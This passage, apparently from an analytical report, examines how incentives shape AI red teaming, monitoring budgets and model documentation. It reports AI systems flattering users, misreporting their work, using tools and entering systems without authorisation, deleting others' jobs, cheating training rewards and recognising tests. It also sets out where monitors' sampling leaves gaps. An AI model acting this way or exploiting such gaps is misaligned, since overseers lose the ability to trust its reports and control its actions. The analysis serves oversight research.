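These lists came from regulators or managers, not directly from a launch date, but a company short of time has good reason to like them. The team can say when it has finished a list, and a regulator can check the result. The engineer in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model neglects care because nobody can measure it. A red team with a keyword list may neglect every harm that isn't on it for much the same reason.

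An engineer at an e-commerce company said regulators were unlikely to single her company out because violations were common in the industry. She said the company put shareholders first. It would avoid being the least compliant company on AI safety but aim only to be "the second least", because the safest company would have to sacrifice customer experience. This is one employee's account of one company, and the strategy depends on regulators punishing only the worst offender. If several companies follow it, though, the least compliant company sets the standard for the others.

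The same engineer thought that computing power affected the scope of red teaming. In her view, market leaders such as Microsoft and Baidu could emphasise security, while companies trying to catch up only wanted to avoid mistakes and keep their users. Ren and colleagues similarly conclude that companies that are behind tend to use scarce chips to make models more capable. The evidence is thin, since none of it comes from the companies' budgets. The conclusion also fits poorly with the reports about OpenAI, a market leader whose testers still complained.

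Some of the narrowing has little to do with money. One interviewee said that testers who know how colleagues trained a model tend to look for the weaknesses its training suggests, and become less creative. Another recalled a manager who told the team to use its imagination and skip any attack already documented online, assuming the engineers would have fixed those. This assumption is risky because a known attack may well work again after the next round of training.

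### Findings that managers overrule

In companies that run attack exercises, a "blue team" defends the system against the red team. Both are supposed to make the product safer, but a successful attack makes the defenders look bad and creates work for them. One of the outsourced testers recalled that the boss implied at the start of an exercise that the red team shouldn't be too harsh, and on the fifth day "subtly hinted" that it should let the blue team win, because this would avoid a lot of trouble later.

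The other outsourced tester worked on an AI system that predicted the weather. The red team got it to produce false disaster reports with some entertaining details, and managers thought at first that these could promote the product on social media. The team then found a way into the system behind the AI and paused the weather sensors connected to it. Managers were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. The team switched off the monitoring features that the attacks needed, but according to the tester, the defenders had no way to fix the underlying flaw.

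The exercise had succeeded in exposing a serious weakness before an enemy did. But fixing it would have meant changing the system's basic design, and stopping the test was cheaper. A firm that sells red teaming has a further problem, because the client who dislikes the result also decides whether to hire the firm again.

Testers who have little standing are easier to overrule, and they would need courage to insist on delaying a launch. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers on the blue team. In another, the red team consisted of four part-time interns. Most companies offered no formal psychological support to testers who spent their days working with violent or pornographic output. At one company, managers gradually moved the pornography work from men, some of whom had objected or left, to women, whom they thought less likely to quit. Ren and colleagues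 conclude that organisations marginalise red teaming even though it is essential work.

### The sycophancy update of April 2025

OpenAI has described in unusual detail how it overruled its own testers. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and published its explanation on 2 May.

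Training was part of the cause. Developers give a model's answers scores, called reward signals, and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

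Before the launch, the results of OpenAI's standard automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who were given the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, which the company informally calls "vibe checks", and some of them said that it felt slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

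OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Managers therefore had to weigh good numbers against an unease that nobody could measure. They chose to launch, which OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

The numbers were also less independent than they looked, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then tested it partly by measuring users' approval, including through the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. If people reward flattery, a model that has learned to flatter will do well in such a test. Only the staff testers in this process could rate an answer lower for being flattering.

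OpenAI's account doesn't mention a deadline, so the case is poor evidence that hurry caused the mistake. It is better evidence that the burden of proof fell on the testers. They would have needed a measurement to stop the launch, while the product team didn't have to show that the testers' unease was baseless. But experienced testers probably feel that something is slightly off before many launches that turn out well, and a company that stopped each time would release very little. OpenAI could perhaps have held the update for a few days while someone worked out what the testers had noticed.

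Until then, the safety tests that could block a release had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The company had used its tests of deception and hallucination (confident false statements) mainly to track progress. It now promised to treat both problems as reasons to stop a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to the views of staff who try the model out, and sometimes let volunteers use an early version first.

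### The launch that OpenAI cancelled

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, over safety concerns (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Wall Street Journal). The model was better than its predecessors at finishing hard tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest than the previous model about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

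Jain said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press). The Associated Press called the decision a delay, and the Journal called it a cancellation. "Cancellation" is more accurate because OpenAI moved its effort to later models, but for customers the result was close to a delay. OpenAI published the safety report for the next version, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on 17 November.

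It was probably easier to stop because testers could point to a measured decline. Six days before the announcement, OpenAI (2026) noted in the system card for GPT-6 Astra that it had updated some of its alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people want, and had included the older model's results on the updated tests. With such figures, a tester can say that the new model is worse than the one already on sale, which is much harder to dismiss than a feeling. The 2025 promise to let deception block a launch may also have helped, though this is an inference.

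OpenAI also lost fairly little by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026) points out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that the company had released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and two more GPT-6 models in the week before the cancellation. Customers already had a strong new model, and OpenAI expected its next ones to be more capable. A delay hurts a company much less when customers are happy with what they have and a better version is a couple of months away.

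The faults would have annoyed paying customers, because a business can't safely hand a long task to an agent that misreports its work and uses tools without permission. Commercial and safety reasons therefore both favoured stopping. They might not both have favoured it if the model had done excellent work but also given slightly better advice on making a weapon.

Finally, OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the company had paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion, and that its new security controls would add an average of 20 percent to the computing needed for parts of training. In the week before the cancellation, OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without authorisation. AI executives were due at the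 White House the day after the announcement. Launching a model known to exceed its instructions would have been hard to defend that week.

OpenAI's leaders had also said publicly that they wanted to slow down. Chief executive Sam Altman had joined others in the industry in calling for it, which should have reduced the fear that a rival would exploit any pause. Three weeks before the cancellation, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki called the idea of "racing forward at all costs" absurd (quoted in Willison, 2026).

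We can't tell from one case which of these conditions mattered most. Pressure to ship also hadn't gone away. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned within days of the cancellation. He wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). OpenAI responded that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage.

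The next release showed a fault similar to one that had stopped GPT-6.1. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the November system card, quotes OpenAI's finding that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI may have mostly fixed the problem, or it may have accepted a smaller version of it. An outsider would need all three models' scores on the same tests to tell which. Mowshowitz also considers GPT-6 Astra badly aligned, which would make matching it a low standard.

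### Is it for show, and are the tools better?

Some critics suspect that companies red team mainly so that they can say they did. Organisational researchers use the term decoupling for a gap between the policy an organisation displays and what it does. Ren and colleagues think that some companies struggling to catch up treat red teaming as a symbolic gesture for regulators. The e-commerce engineer's account supports this, and so does the boss who wanted the defenders to win, since managers can't learn anything from an exercise if they have decided its result in advance.

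One way to judge whether red teaming is merely for show is to ask whether any finding could have changed the release. At the weather company, apparently no finding that required a redesign could have. At OpenAI, a finding led to a cancelled launch in September 2026, so red teaming and related tests there are not merely for show. Companies may still fix the easy problems and find reasons to ignore the harder ones. A single cancelled launch can't rule this out, because outsiders don't know how many other warnings managers heard and set aside. Even then, testing does some good, because a red team that can't stop a launch may still get a filter improved before customers use the product.

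The defence that better tools allow faster testing is partly right. Software can send a model thousands of attacks overnight, and in the table of evaluators above, making four times as many attempts a day helped nearly as much as extending access from five days to four weeks. Dry runs also save time. One of the Chinese testers used ChatGPT to rewrite a few good pieces of misinformation into many variants, and his small team went on to lead exercises that the defenders had led before. But 11 of 15 interviewees said that, despite high hopes for automated tools, they didn't rely on the available ones, which they found inaccurate or unsuited to their work. Tools have improved since those interviews, so this evidence is weaker now.

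Faster testing helps less with problems that can't be solved by running more tests. Laboratory trials like the one Anthropic supported are slow however fast the software is. Models are also getting better at recognising tests. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than its predecessor, and a thousand clean results mean little if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. An automated test also covers only what somebody thought of in advance. OpenAI could have run its April 2025 tests a hundred times faster and still released the sycophantic update, because none of them measured sycophancy. Staff who talked to the model had already noticed that something was wrong, but managers needed to give their doubts more weight.

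## What decides whether monitoring is funded?

Monitoring is harder to fund than pre-launch testing because it continues for as long as anyone uses the model. A manager can approve four weeks of testing as a single expense, but monitoring needs money every year, and the cost grows with the number of users.

Monitoring can also slow researchers down. A monitor that blocks an agent's actions as they happen will sometimes block harmless ones, so the researcher has to wait or find another way to do the job. Installing a monitor can interrupt work too. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks that summer while it built a monitor for them. In these environments, a model practises simulated tasks and earns rewards.

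The monitor is usually another AI model, so it uses computing power that could go to research or customers. It may have to read far more than the agent writes, since a coding agent can read thousands of lines of a program to change ten.

When monitoring works, little seems to happen, so the people who run it get little credit, like others who prevent problems. A quiet month may also just mean that the monitor missed something.

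### How many reviewers does a company need?

Suppose a company's agents run a million sessions a day, and its monitor flags 0.1% of them for a person to read. At 20 minutes each, those 1,000 alerts take 333 hours to read, a day's work for about 42 full-time reviewers (more if the agents also run at weekends). The company could raise the monitor's threshold so that it flags only the 100 most suspicious sessions. That would take about four reviewers, but the monitor would miss more of the sessions it is meant to catch.

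How much more depends on how well the monitor ranks the sessions. Suppose 20 of the million are really harmful, and that 16 of these are among the top 1,000 and eight among the top 100. (All these figures are invented.)

| | 1,000 alerts a day | 100 alerts a day |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time reviewers | 42 | 4 |
| Harmful sessions found, out of 20 | 16 | 8 |
| Alerts read for each harmful session found | 63 | 13 |
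| Yearly cost at $200,000 a reviewer | $8.4 million | $0.8 million |

The 38 extra reviewers cost $7.6 million a year and find eight more harmful sessions a day, or about 2,000 in a working year, which works out to $3,800 each. The manager has to decide whether to fund them before knowing how serious those sessions will be. The company may reasonably decide that this is too much if a typical session is an agent deleting a colleague's files, but $7.6 million may be cheap if one of the 2,000 is an agent copying itself to an outside server.

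With the lower threshold, a reviewer who reads 24 alerts a day finds a harmful session only about once every two and a half days. People who see mostly false alarms may start to dismiss real ones. At Anthropic, automated monitors check training environments for faults, such as ways for a model to earn rewards by cheating. Human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the warnings as false positives, and the faulty environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic doesn't blame fatigue, but says that by spring 2026 it was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them.

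A second AI filter can reduce the number of alerts people have to read. Anthropic uses one for its internal agents, and about 50 cases a week reach its researchers, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). At 20 minutes each, 50 cases would take about 17 hours, less than half of one person's working week. Real cases may take much longer, but reviewers' pay is probably a small part of the system's cost.

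The savings depend on the second filter not discarding real alerts. A company can check this by running simulated attacks through the whole system and counting how many reach a person. If it counts only how many the first monitor flags, it will overestimate its protection.

### What OpenAI's safety teams received

AI companies seldom publish what they spend on monitoring, so the best-known figure is for a different kind of safety work. In mid-2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to its "superalignment" team, which was meant to stop future AI from disempowering or killing humanity. According to the newsletter Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker investigation, the team got about 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware, and OpenAI later dissolved it.

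Different ways of measuring the promised fifth can't explain a gap this large. Even if OpenAI meant a fifth of the computing power it owned in mid-2023 and then tripled its total, the team would still have been due about 7 percent of the new total. But the team did research rather than monitoring, and a company might be more willing to fund a live monitoring system because switching it off has an immediate effect.

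The promise was nevertheless easier to break than it looks, because it covered several years. Teams with launch dates want the safety team's computing power every week, and a manager can keep postponing the safety team's share without ever deciding to cancel it. A monthly minimum would be harder to postpone.

A more recent dispute is about how OpenAI organises its safety staff. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that the company disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July 2026. Senior staff in existing teams reportedly took over its work on catastrophic risks, with separate people responsible for biological risk and for cybersecurity. The company reportedly described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public.

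OpenAI denied the report the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

Both sides agree that specialists in different areas now lead the work, so they mainly disagree about whether this arrangement is still a team. Nobody appears to have lost a job, so the episode is weak evidence of a cut. The change could still affect funding. The head of a single team can compare all the severe risks and ask for money where the need is greatest, whereas a specialist inside a larger team may have to compete with that team's other projects. But specialists who work close to the researchers may learn about problems sooner, and Jain could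 still argue for all of them. She evidently kept some influence, since she was the one who explained in September why GPT-6.1 Astra had not met the company's standard.

### How much of their own use do companies monitor?

In *We can't trust them completely*, Gioino (October 2026) reported a warning from Alan Chan and Sam Manning, two researchers at GovAI, that AI companies often run their most powerful models internally with important safeguards switched off. Chan thought that this and too little red teaming were "potentially a factor" in some recent incidents, though he didn't name one. He was speaking at a press briefing and relying on what companies had disclosed, so we can't tell from his warning how common the practice is.

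OpenAI has confirmed that it deliberately left safeguards off in the test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. Its monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. Anthropic has confirmed that its models were running without the filters and monitoring used on public versions when they broke into three companies' systems during tests.

Switching off filters makes sense in such a test, because a model that refuses to hack can't show how well it hacks. But the testers could have kept monitoring on, because a monitor can watch a model and alert a person without making the model refuse. When outside organisations test its models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards, Anthropic now asks them to monitor the models continuously and stop any run that goes beyond its permitted limits.

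Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has an appendix on how the company monitors internal use. A security blogger listed the share of each kind of activity that Anthropic's automated monitors check. The last two columns below, calculated from those shares, give the chance that a monitor checks at least one of 10 or 100 harmful items if it picks items at random.

| Internal activity | Share checked | At least one of 10 | At least one of 100 |
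|---|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from common agent software | All | 100% | 100% |
| Consequential actions by common coding agents | 25% | 94% | over 99% |
| Other output with extended reasoning that involves tools | 5% | 40% | over 99% |
| Other activity that involves tools | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently | 0.2% | 2% |

Sampling works well against an agent that misbehaves repeatedly in a closely watched area, but badly against a single harmful act or anything in the last two rows. The monitor may also fail to recognise a harmful item that it checks. For activity in the first and third rows, it reads only what the model wrote and not the request the model was answering, which is cheaper but leaves out useful context.

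Low rates make sense for activity that is nearly always harmless, and Anthropic had focused its monitoring where it expected trouble. But according to the blogger, the hacking incidents that led the company to raise its estimate of the risk all occurred in the category with a 0.2% rate. Anthropic similarly says its security work in the spring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other organisations. It watched some high-risk evaluations as they happened but generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards.

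In another incident, an Anthropic employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs running there. Staff found out from the missing jobs, not from a monitor. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but without a record, it can't confirm this. It has since added controls that would very probably have prevented the incident, although in August its monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all use of such computers.

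Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the August report externally for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They considered Anthropic's claim that there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting on unintended aims. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough and less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples left out of the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

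The review was fairly brief. Jurkovic and colleagues based it only on the internal version of Anthropic's report and didn't inspect the monitoring themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and METR changed only minor wording and some details of method in response to Anthropic's comments. Anthropic had a reasonable motive for withholding the examples, because a description of a monitor's weaknesses could help a future model evade it. But withholding them also gives customers and investors, who might otherwise press the company to spend more, a more reassuring account than METR saw.

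If METR is right about why the risk is low, the case for funding monitoring will get stronger as the models improve. A company that waits until its models are dangerous will have to build much of its monitoring system when it most needs a working one.

In late October, OpenAI said in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. A week earlier, Claims Journal had reported in *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) that outside testers had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring.

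OpenAI's monitoring system starts with probes, which look for signs of trouble in a model's internal activity. The later layers are an AI reviewer, an AI agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and finally a human response. This kind of design makes wide coverage much cheaper. If the probes pass 1% of activity to a reviewer that costs 50 times as much per item, the reviewer adds only 50% to the cost of the probes. But the later layers can't catch anything the probes miss.

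A promise to monitor every run is also easier to enforce than a sampling rate, because a single unmonitored run breaks it. But the promise doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on the results, since a company could monitor everything and still set the threshold for human review so high that almost nothing meets it.

### When a monitor flags a customer

Monitoring customers creates a conflict of interest that internal monitoring doesn't, because the suspect is also paying the company. Suppose a security firm spends $3 million a year on a model, and the monitor flags one of its accounts for apparently attacking a hospital. The firm may be testing the hospital's defences with permission, or somebody may have stolen its password. If a reviewer blocks the account by mistake, the customer will complain to the sales team the same day, whereas the company may never find out about an account that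 was wrongly left open. A reviewer who is unsure therefore has a reason to leave the account open, at least until a scandal makes that riskier than blocking it.

It is hard to check how often this happens, because there are few detailed public accounts of staff deciding what to do about a flagged customer. Companies publish more about the misuse itself. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and tries to measure how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of the harm. Such reports help other companies recognise attackers, but they are less useful for judging the monitoring, since a company can only describe misuse it eventually noticed.

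Better monitoring can also drive customers away. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, although some customers have had arrangements under which it kept none. Its reason is that an attacker can spread an attack over many requests that each look harmless. It says it needed to compare requests over time to catch several attacks that used customers' stolen accounts or keys. The blogger expects some heavily regulated customers to leave because of the change.

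The best-documented failure to review suspicious use involved contractors rather than customers. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons didn't run on the conversations of outside workers who give feedback on its models. The gap covered about 133 million exchanges and roughly 50,000 people, whom only the contracting firms had vetted. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* called this the most serious disclosure in the August report. The setting that switched off the filters also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged, so staff had no alerts to review.

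Anthropic later ran another model over the conversations it had kept. The model flagged 62 conversations that weren't red teaming, and the company found no evidence of worrying misuse in them. At 20 minutes each, a person could read 62 conversations in about three days, so cost probably doesn't explain the gap. It seems more likely that nobody had the job of checking that the filters were on, and a larger budget for reviewers wouldn't have fixed that.

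### Does the money arrive only after an incident?

Much monitoring seems to be funded in response to security incidents. Within about a month of disclosing that its models had broken into other companies' systems, Anthropic had built a monitor that stops a model from trying to escape a test, moved its riskier hacking tests to better-isolated computers and extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents. OpenAI accepted costly new security controls after the Hugging Face intrusion. Neither company had considered these measures urgent enough to complete before the incidents.

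In April 2026, three months before it disclosed the break-ins, Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and stopped developing most new features. Some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic says its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because its own use of agents had outgrown its traditional monitoring. The effort covered much more than monitoring but not the evaluations where the incidents occurred. Still, it was expensive, and no public scandal had forced it.

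In the same month, Anthropic stopped all changes to its main training environments for about a month and rebuilt its review process. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use. Here the company was reacting to problems its own staff had found. Faults were appearing faster than staff could fix them, and some training runs had accidentally rewarded models for what they wrote in their private reasoning, which may teach a model to hide its real thinking. Two months earlier, staff had thrown away three days of training after noticing that a model was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer.

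OpenAI did something similar with a model designed to work for long periods. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that limited internal use revealed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and used what it had learned to build new tests.

In these cases, monitoring or close observation produced the evidence for spending more on safety. Monitoring lets a company find small problems and fix them before they become large ones, but a company that barely monitors its models finds nothing and may conclude that it doesn't need to monitor them. Its monitoring could then stay poor for years, until an incident that nobody can overlook.

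Most of this evidence comes from the companies, and Anthropic described its April spending only after the July incidents, when it had an interest in showing that it had already taken security seriously. Incidents also make companies publish more, so some of the spending that seems to follow an incident may have started earlier without being disclosed. More capable models could also cause both more incidents and more spending, in which case the two would rise together even if managers planned well ahead.

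Companies could settle much of this by publishing, every three months, the hours of human review and the computing power they devote to monitoring for each million agent sessions. If incidents drive the budget, these figures should jump after each incident and then fall as use grows. In the staffing example, a company that kept its 42 reviewers while its agents' sessions doubled would have to give each alert ten minutes instead of 20 or leave half the alerts unread, even though its budget would look unchanged. If managers plan ahead, the figures should rise before a company gives its agents more freedom, and they should not fall during a year without serious incidents. A rise at a company that had never had a serious incident would be especially informative, although its managers might be reacting to an incident at a rival.

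## Who has a reason to write and read model documentation?

Margaret Mitchell and eight colleagues proposed model cards in 2019, hoping that developers would think harder about a model's effects if they had to describe them. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023) lists nine sections in the proposed card, on matters such as intended uses, training data, ethical risks and accuracy for different groups of people.

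Suppose a developer has built a system that detects smiles in photographs, one of the examples in the proposal, and it is right 95 percent of the time. To fill in the card, she has to measure its accuracy for each group separately, and she finds that it is only 80 percent for people over 70 (both figures are invented). If she is still training the model, she can collect more photographs of older people, but the night before the launch she can only add a warning or leave the section blank. Her choice may depend on who will read the card and what they could do about the problem.

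### What a reader can do with a card

The person who makes the release decision usually learns more from internal reports than from the model card, which staff may finish only days before the launch. The card can still affect the decision because other people will see it. If a test goes badly, the company must fix the problem, publish the result or omit it from the card, and the prospect of bad publicity makes fixing the problem more attractive. But publication also gives the company a reason to avoid tests that might go badly.

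A customer wants to know whether the model suits a particular job. In its card for PeopleNet, which detects people and bags in images, Nvidia warns that the model may do badly on objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels or more than 20 percent hidden. A shop that wants to count its visitors with a ceiling camera can check both points in a few minutes. It would probably learn more by running the model on an hour of its own video. Customers therefore need documentation mainly for what they can't test themselves, such as rare failures or features they don't know exist. (Boeing, for example, left a flight-control system out of the 737 MAX pilots' manual.) Customers have much less reason to read about the dangers a model poses to other people.

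Outside critics, such as researchers and journalists, have the strongest reason to read closely, but they can't stop a launch. They can compare a system card with the company's promises or the previous model's results, as Mowshowitz did when he used OpenAI's system card to criticise GPT-6.2 Astra. A developer that expects such readers has a reason to avoid false statements, but also a reason to be vague about anything embarrassing.

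### What developers wrote in 2022

Much of the research on model cards uses data from Hugging Face in 2022. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the 74,970 models on the site that October. Of these, 32,111 (about 43 percent) had a card, and they accounted for 90.5 percent of downloads. The researchers then used an automated keyword search to work out which sections of the cards developers had filled in.

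| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15% | 47% |
| Citation | 14% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2% | 9% |

Developers were much more likely to describe how they had trained a model than how well it worked or where it failed. This makes sense if they were writing for other developers. A training section helps another developer reuse the model and shows off the author's work, whereas a list of faults may discourage that developer from using it. The gap was also growing, as training sections became more common and most other sections became rarer.

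Of the developers of the 100 most downloaded models who wrote about limitations, 89 percent included a disclaimer, for instance that the model was "not intended for production". Fewer than 12 percent of all cards with a limitations section included a disclaimer. Disclaimers can protect readers, but they also protect the writer and take less work than testing the model.

The effort of writing a section seems to matter too. Of the 639 cards with an environmental section, 542 matched the templates of automatic model-building tools, which generate part of the card. A person may have written the section on the other 97, or 0.3 percent of all cards.

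For *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*, Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023) read a random sample of 378 cards from July 2022. Only one had a section on ethics. About 31 percent had a heading for intended uses with nothing under it, probably because the developer started from a template and never finished it.

Bhat and colleagues looked beyond Hugging Face, assessing 132 model documents, including 28 from companies, with 22 yes-or-no questions about what each one covered. Eighteen of the 22 kinds of information were each missing from more than half of the documents. Only 32 percent covered situations in which people should not use the model, and only 35 percent discussed bias or ethics. Fewer than 10 percent described how the developers had dealt with an ethical problem. Companies did better than most, scoring highest on 11 questions,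 but some of their answers gave little detail. One company's ethics section stated only that the company had tried to avoid bias by leaving out demographic data.

Bhat and colleagues think that development teams put more pressing concerns, such as reaching the market quickly, ahead of documentation. This is plausible, but they didn't interview the teams, and a basic card doesn't take long to write. For the study by Liang and colleagues, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards of about 600 words in an average of 40 minutes each. The employee was documenting models that were already popular, so the cards might have informed readers but came too late to make the developers think while building the models.

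All three studies mostly cover models far smaller than those of today's leading companies, and they measured whether a section existed, which is easier to judge than whether its contents were true. They are good evidence that a template alone doesn't get people to write about ethics or limitations, but weaker evidence about a company with a paid documentation team.

### Does anyone read them?

Those 40-minute cards were part of an experiment. In November 2022, Liang and colleagues added them to 42 fairly popular models that had no card, or one of 100 words or fewer. They compared each model's downloads in the three weeks before and after, and did the same for 92 similar models that they left alone.

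The results differed between the two batches. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29 percent (95 percent confidence interval 11 to 48 percent), while the comparison models showed no significant change. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch, which got their cards a week earlier, rose by 2.2 percent, about the same as the 2.4 percent for the comparison models. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. But Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and should have affected the comparison models too. The experiment shows at most that adding a model card sometimes increases downloads.

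Even a clear rise in downloads wouldn't show that people had read the cards. More text may make a model easier to find in a search or its page look more professional. Reading a card can also reduce downloads, if a customer learns that the model is wrong for the job. A card's completeness doesn't show whether people read it either, because it depends only on what the developer wrote.

A laboratory study by Bhat and colleagues comes closer to measuring reading. They gave 16 people a model and an incomplete card and asked them to improve the documentation, without telling them that the card contradicted the model's code in three places. Three people corrected two of the mistakes and the other 13 corrected one. The participants spent about 40 minutes trying to improve the card, so a customer who skims one before a purchase will probably notice less.

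Half of the participants also had a tool that displayed the card's sections beside their work and warned them about empty ones. Three of these eight added something about ethics, such as the model's use of race and ethnicity, while none of the eight without the tool did. This result is encouraging but may be luck. If three of the 16 were going to write about ethics anyway, random assignment would put all three in the group with the tool one time in ten. Bhat and colleagues also say that the study couldn't test reminders well, because they had just told everyone about model cards. The 2019 proposal was meant to make developers reconsider the model itself, which is hard to observe in an hour.

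Some critics read the much longer documents that leading AI companies now publish. One security blogger, for example, worked through Anthropic's risk report. But such readers are unusually motivated, so we can infer little from them about whether customers or executives read these documents.

### Documents that arrive late

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. In the meantime, a Google executive told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that the company had already tested the model's safety. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, explaining that it wasn't a frontier model (one of the most capable available). xAI launched Grok 4 that July and published its model card in August.

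OpenAI's explanation is partly convincing, because it published a system card for a more capable model, o3, in the same week. Still, both Google and OpenAI justified the missing cards with labels they had chosen themselves, and people were already using the models. A card that comes three weeks late can't inform the release decision or help a customer who has already switched. Critics can still use it, though fewer people may be paying attention by then.

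Pressure on testing may also make the model card late. Its writers need the test results, so if the tests finish just before the launch, the writers have to hurry, publish late or leave things out.

Scores on a broader measure of disclosure, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, have also fallen. University researchers use the index to grade developers on how much they reveal about their models. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025, a decline that Zhu (2026) notes in *Silent Revision*. Some of the fall may come from changes to the index, since the 2025 edition had new questions and covered some companies for the first time. The index also measures only what companies disclose, so a company could score well with documents that nobody reads.

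### Changes that companies didn't announce

A critic who wants to judge a system card needs to know what the company had promised to test. Companies make these promises in their safety frameworks, which they revise. If a company drops a test from its framework, its next system card can leave the test out and still comply.

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how easily readers can follow such revisions. Twelve developers had published frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, and seven had issued more than one labelled version. Zhu traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions and asked whether each had changed in a way that mattered, for example in what it covered, who had to act or how firm it was. If it had, Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn about the change.

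Suppose an old framework requires outside testing before every release, and the new one allows it "where appropriate". If the company states in the changelog that outside testing is now optional, Zhu counts the change as announced. If the company states only that it has updated its approach to outside testing, the change is partly announced. If it doesn't mention outside testing in the changelog, the change is silent.

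Eight of the revisions came with an account, and they contained 392 changes that mattered. Companies announced 140 of these, partly announced 134 and passed over 118 in silence. Zhu calculates two rates from these figures:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all changes = (118 + 134) / 392 = 64%

lenient rate = silent / all changes = 118 / 392 = 30%

So for about a third of the changes, the company gave readers a hint but left them to find the details.

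| Revision | Changes that mattered | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 47 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 42 | 30 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 67% | 42% |
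| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 | 21 | 9 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 11 | 71% | 25% |
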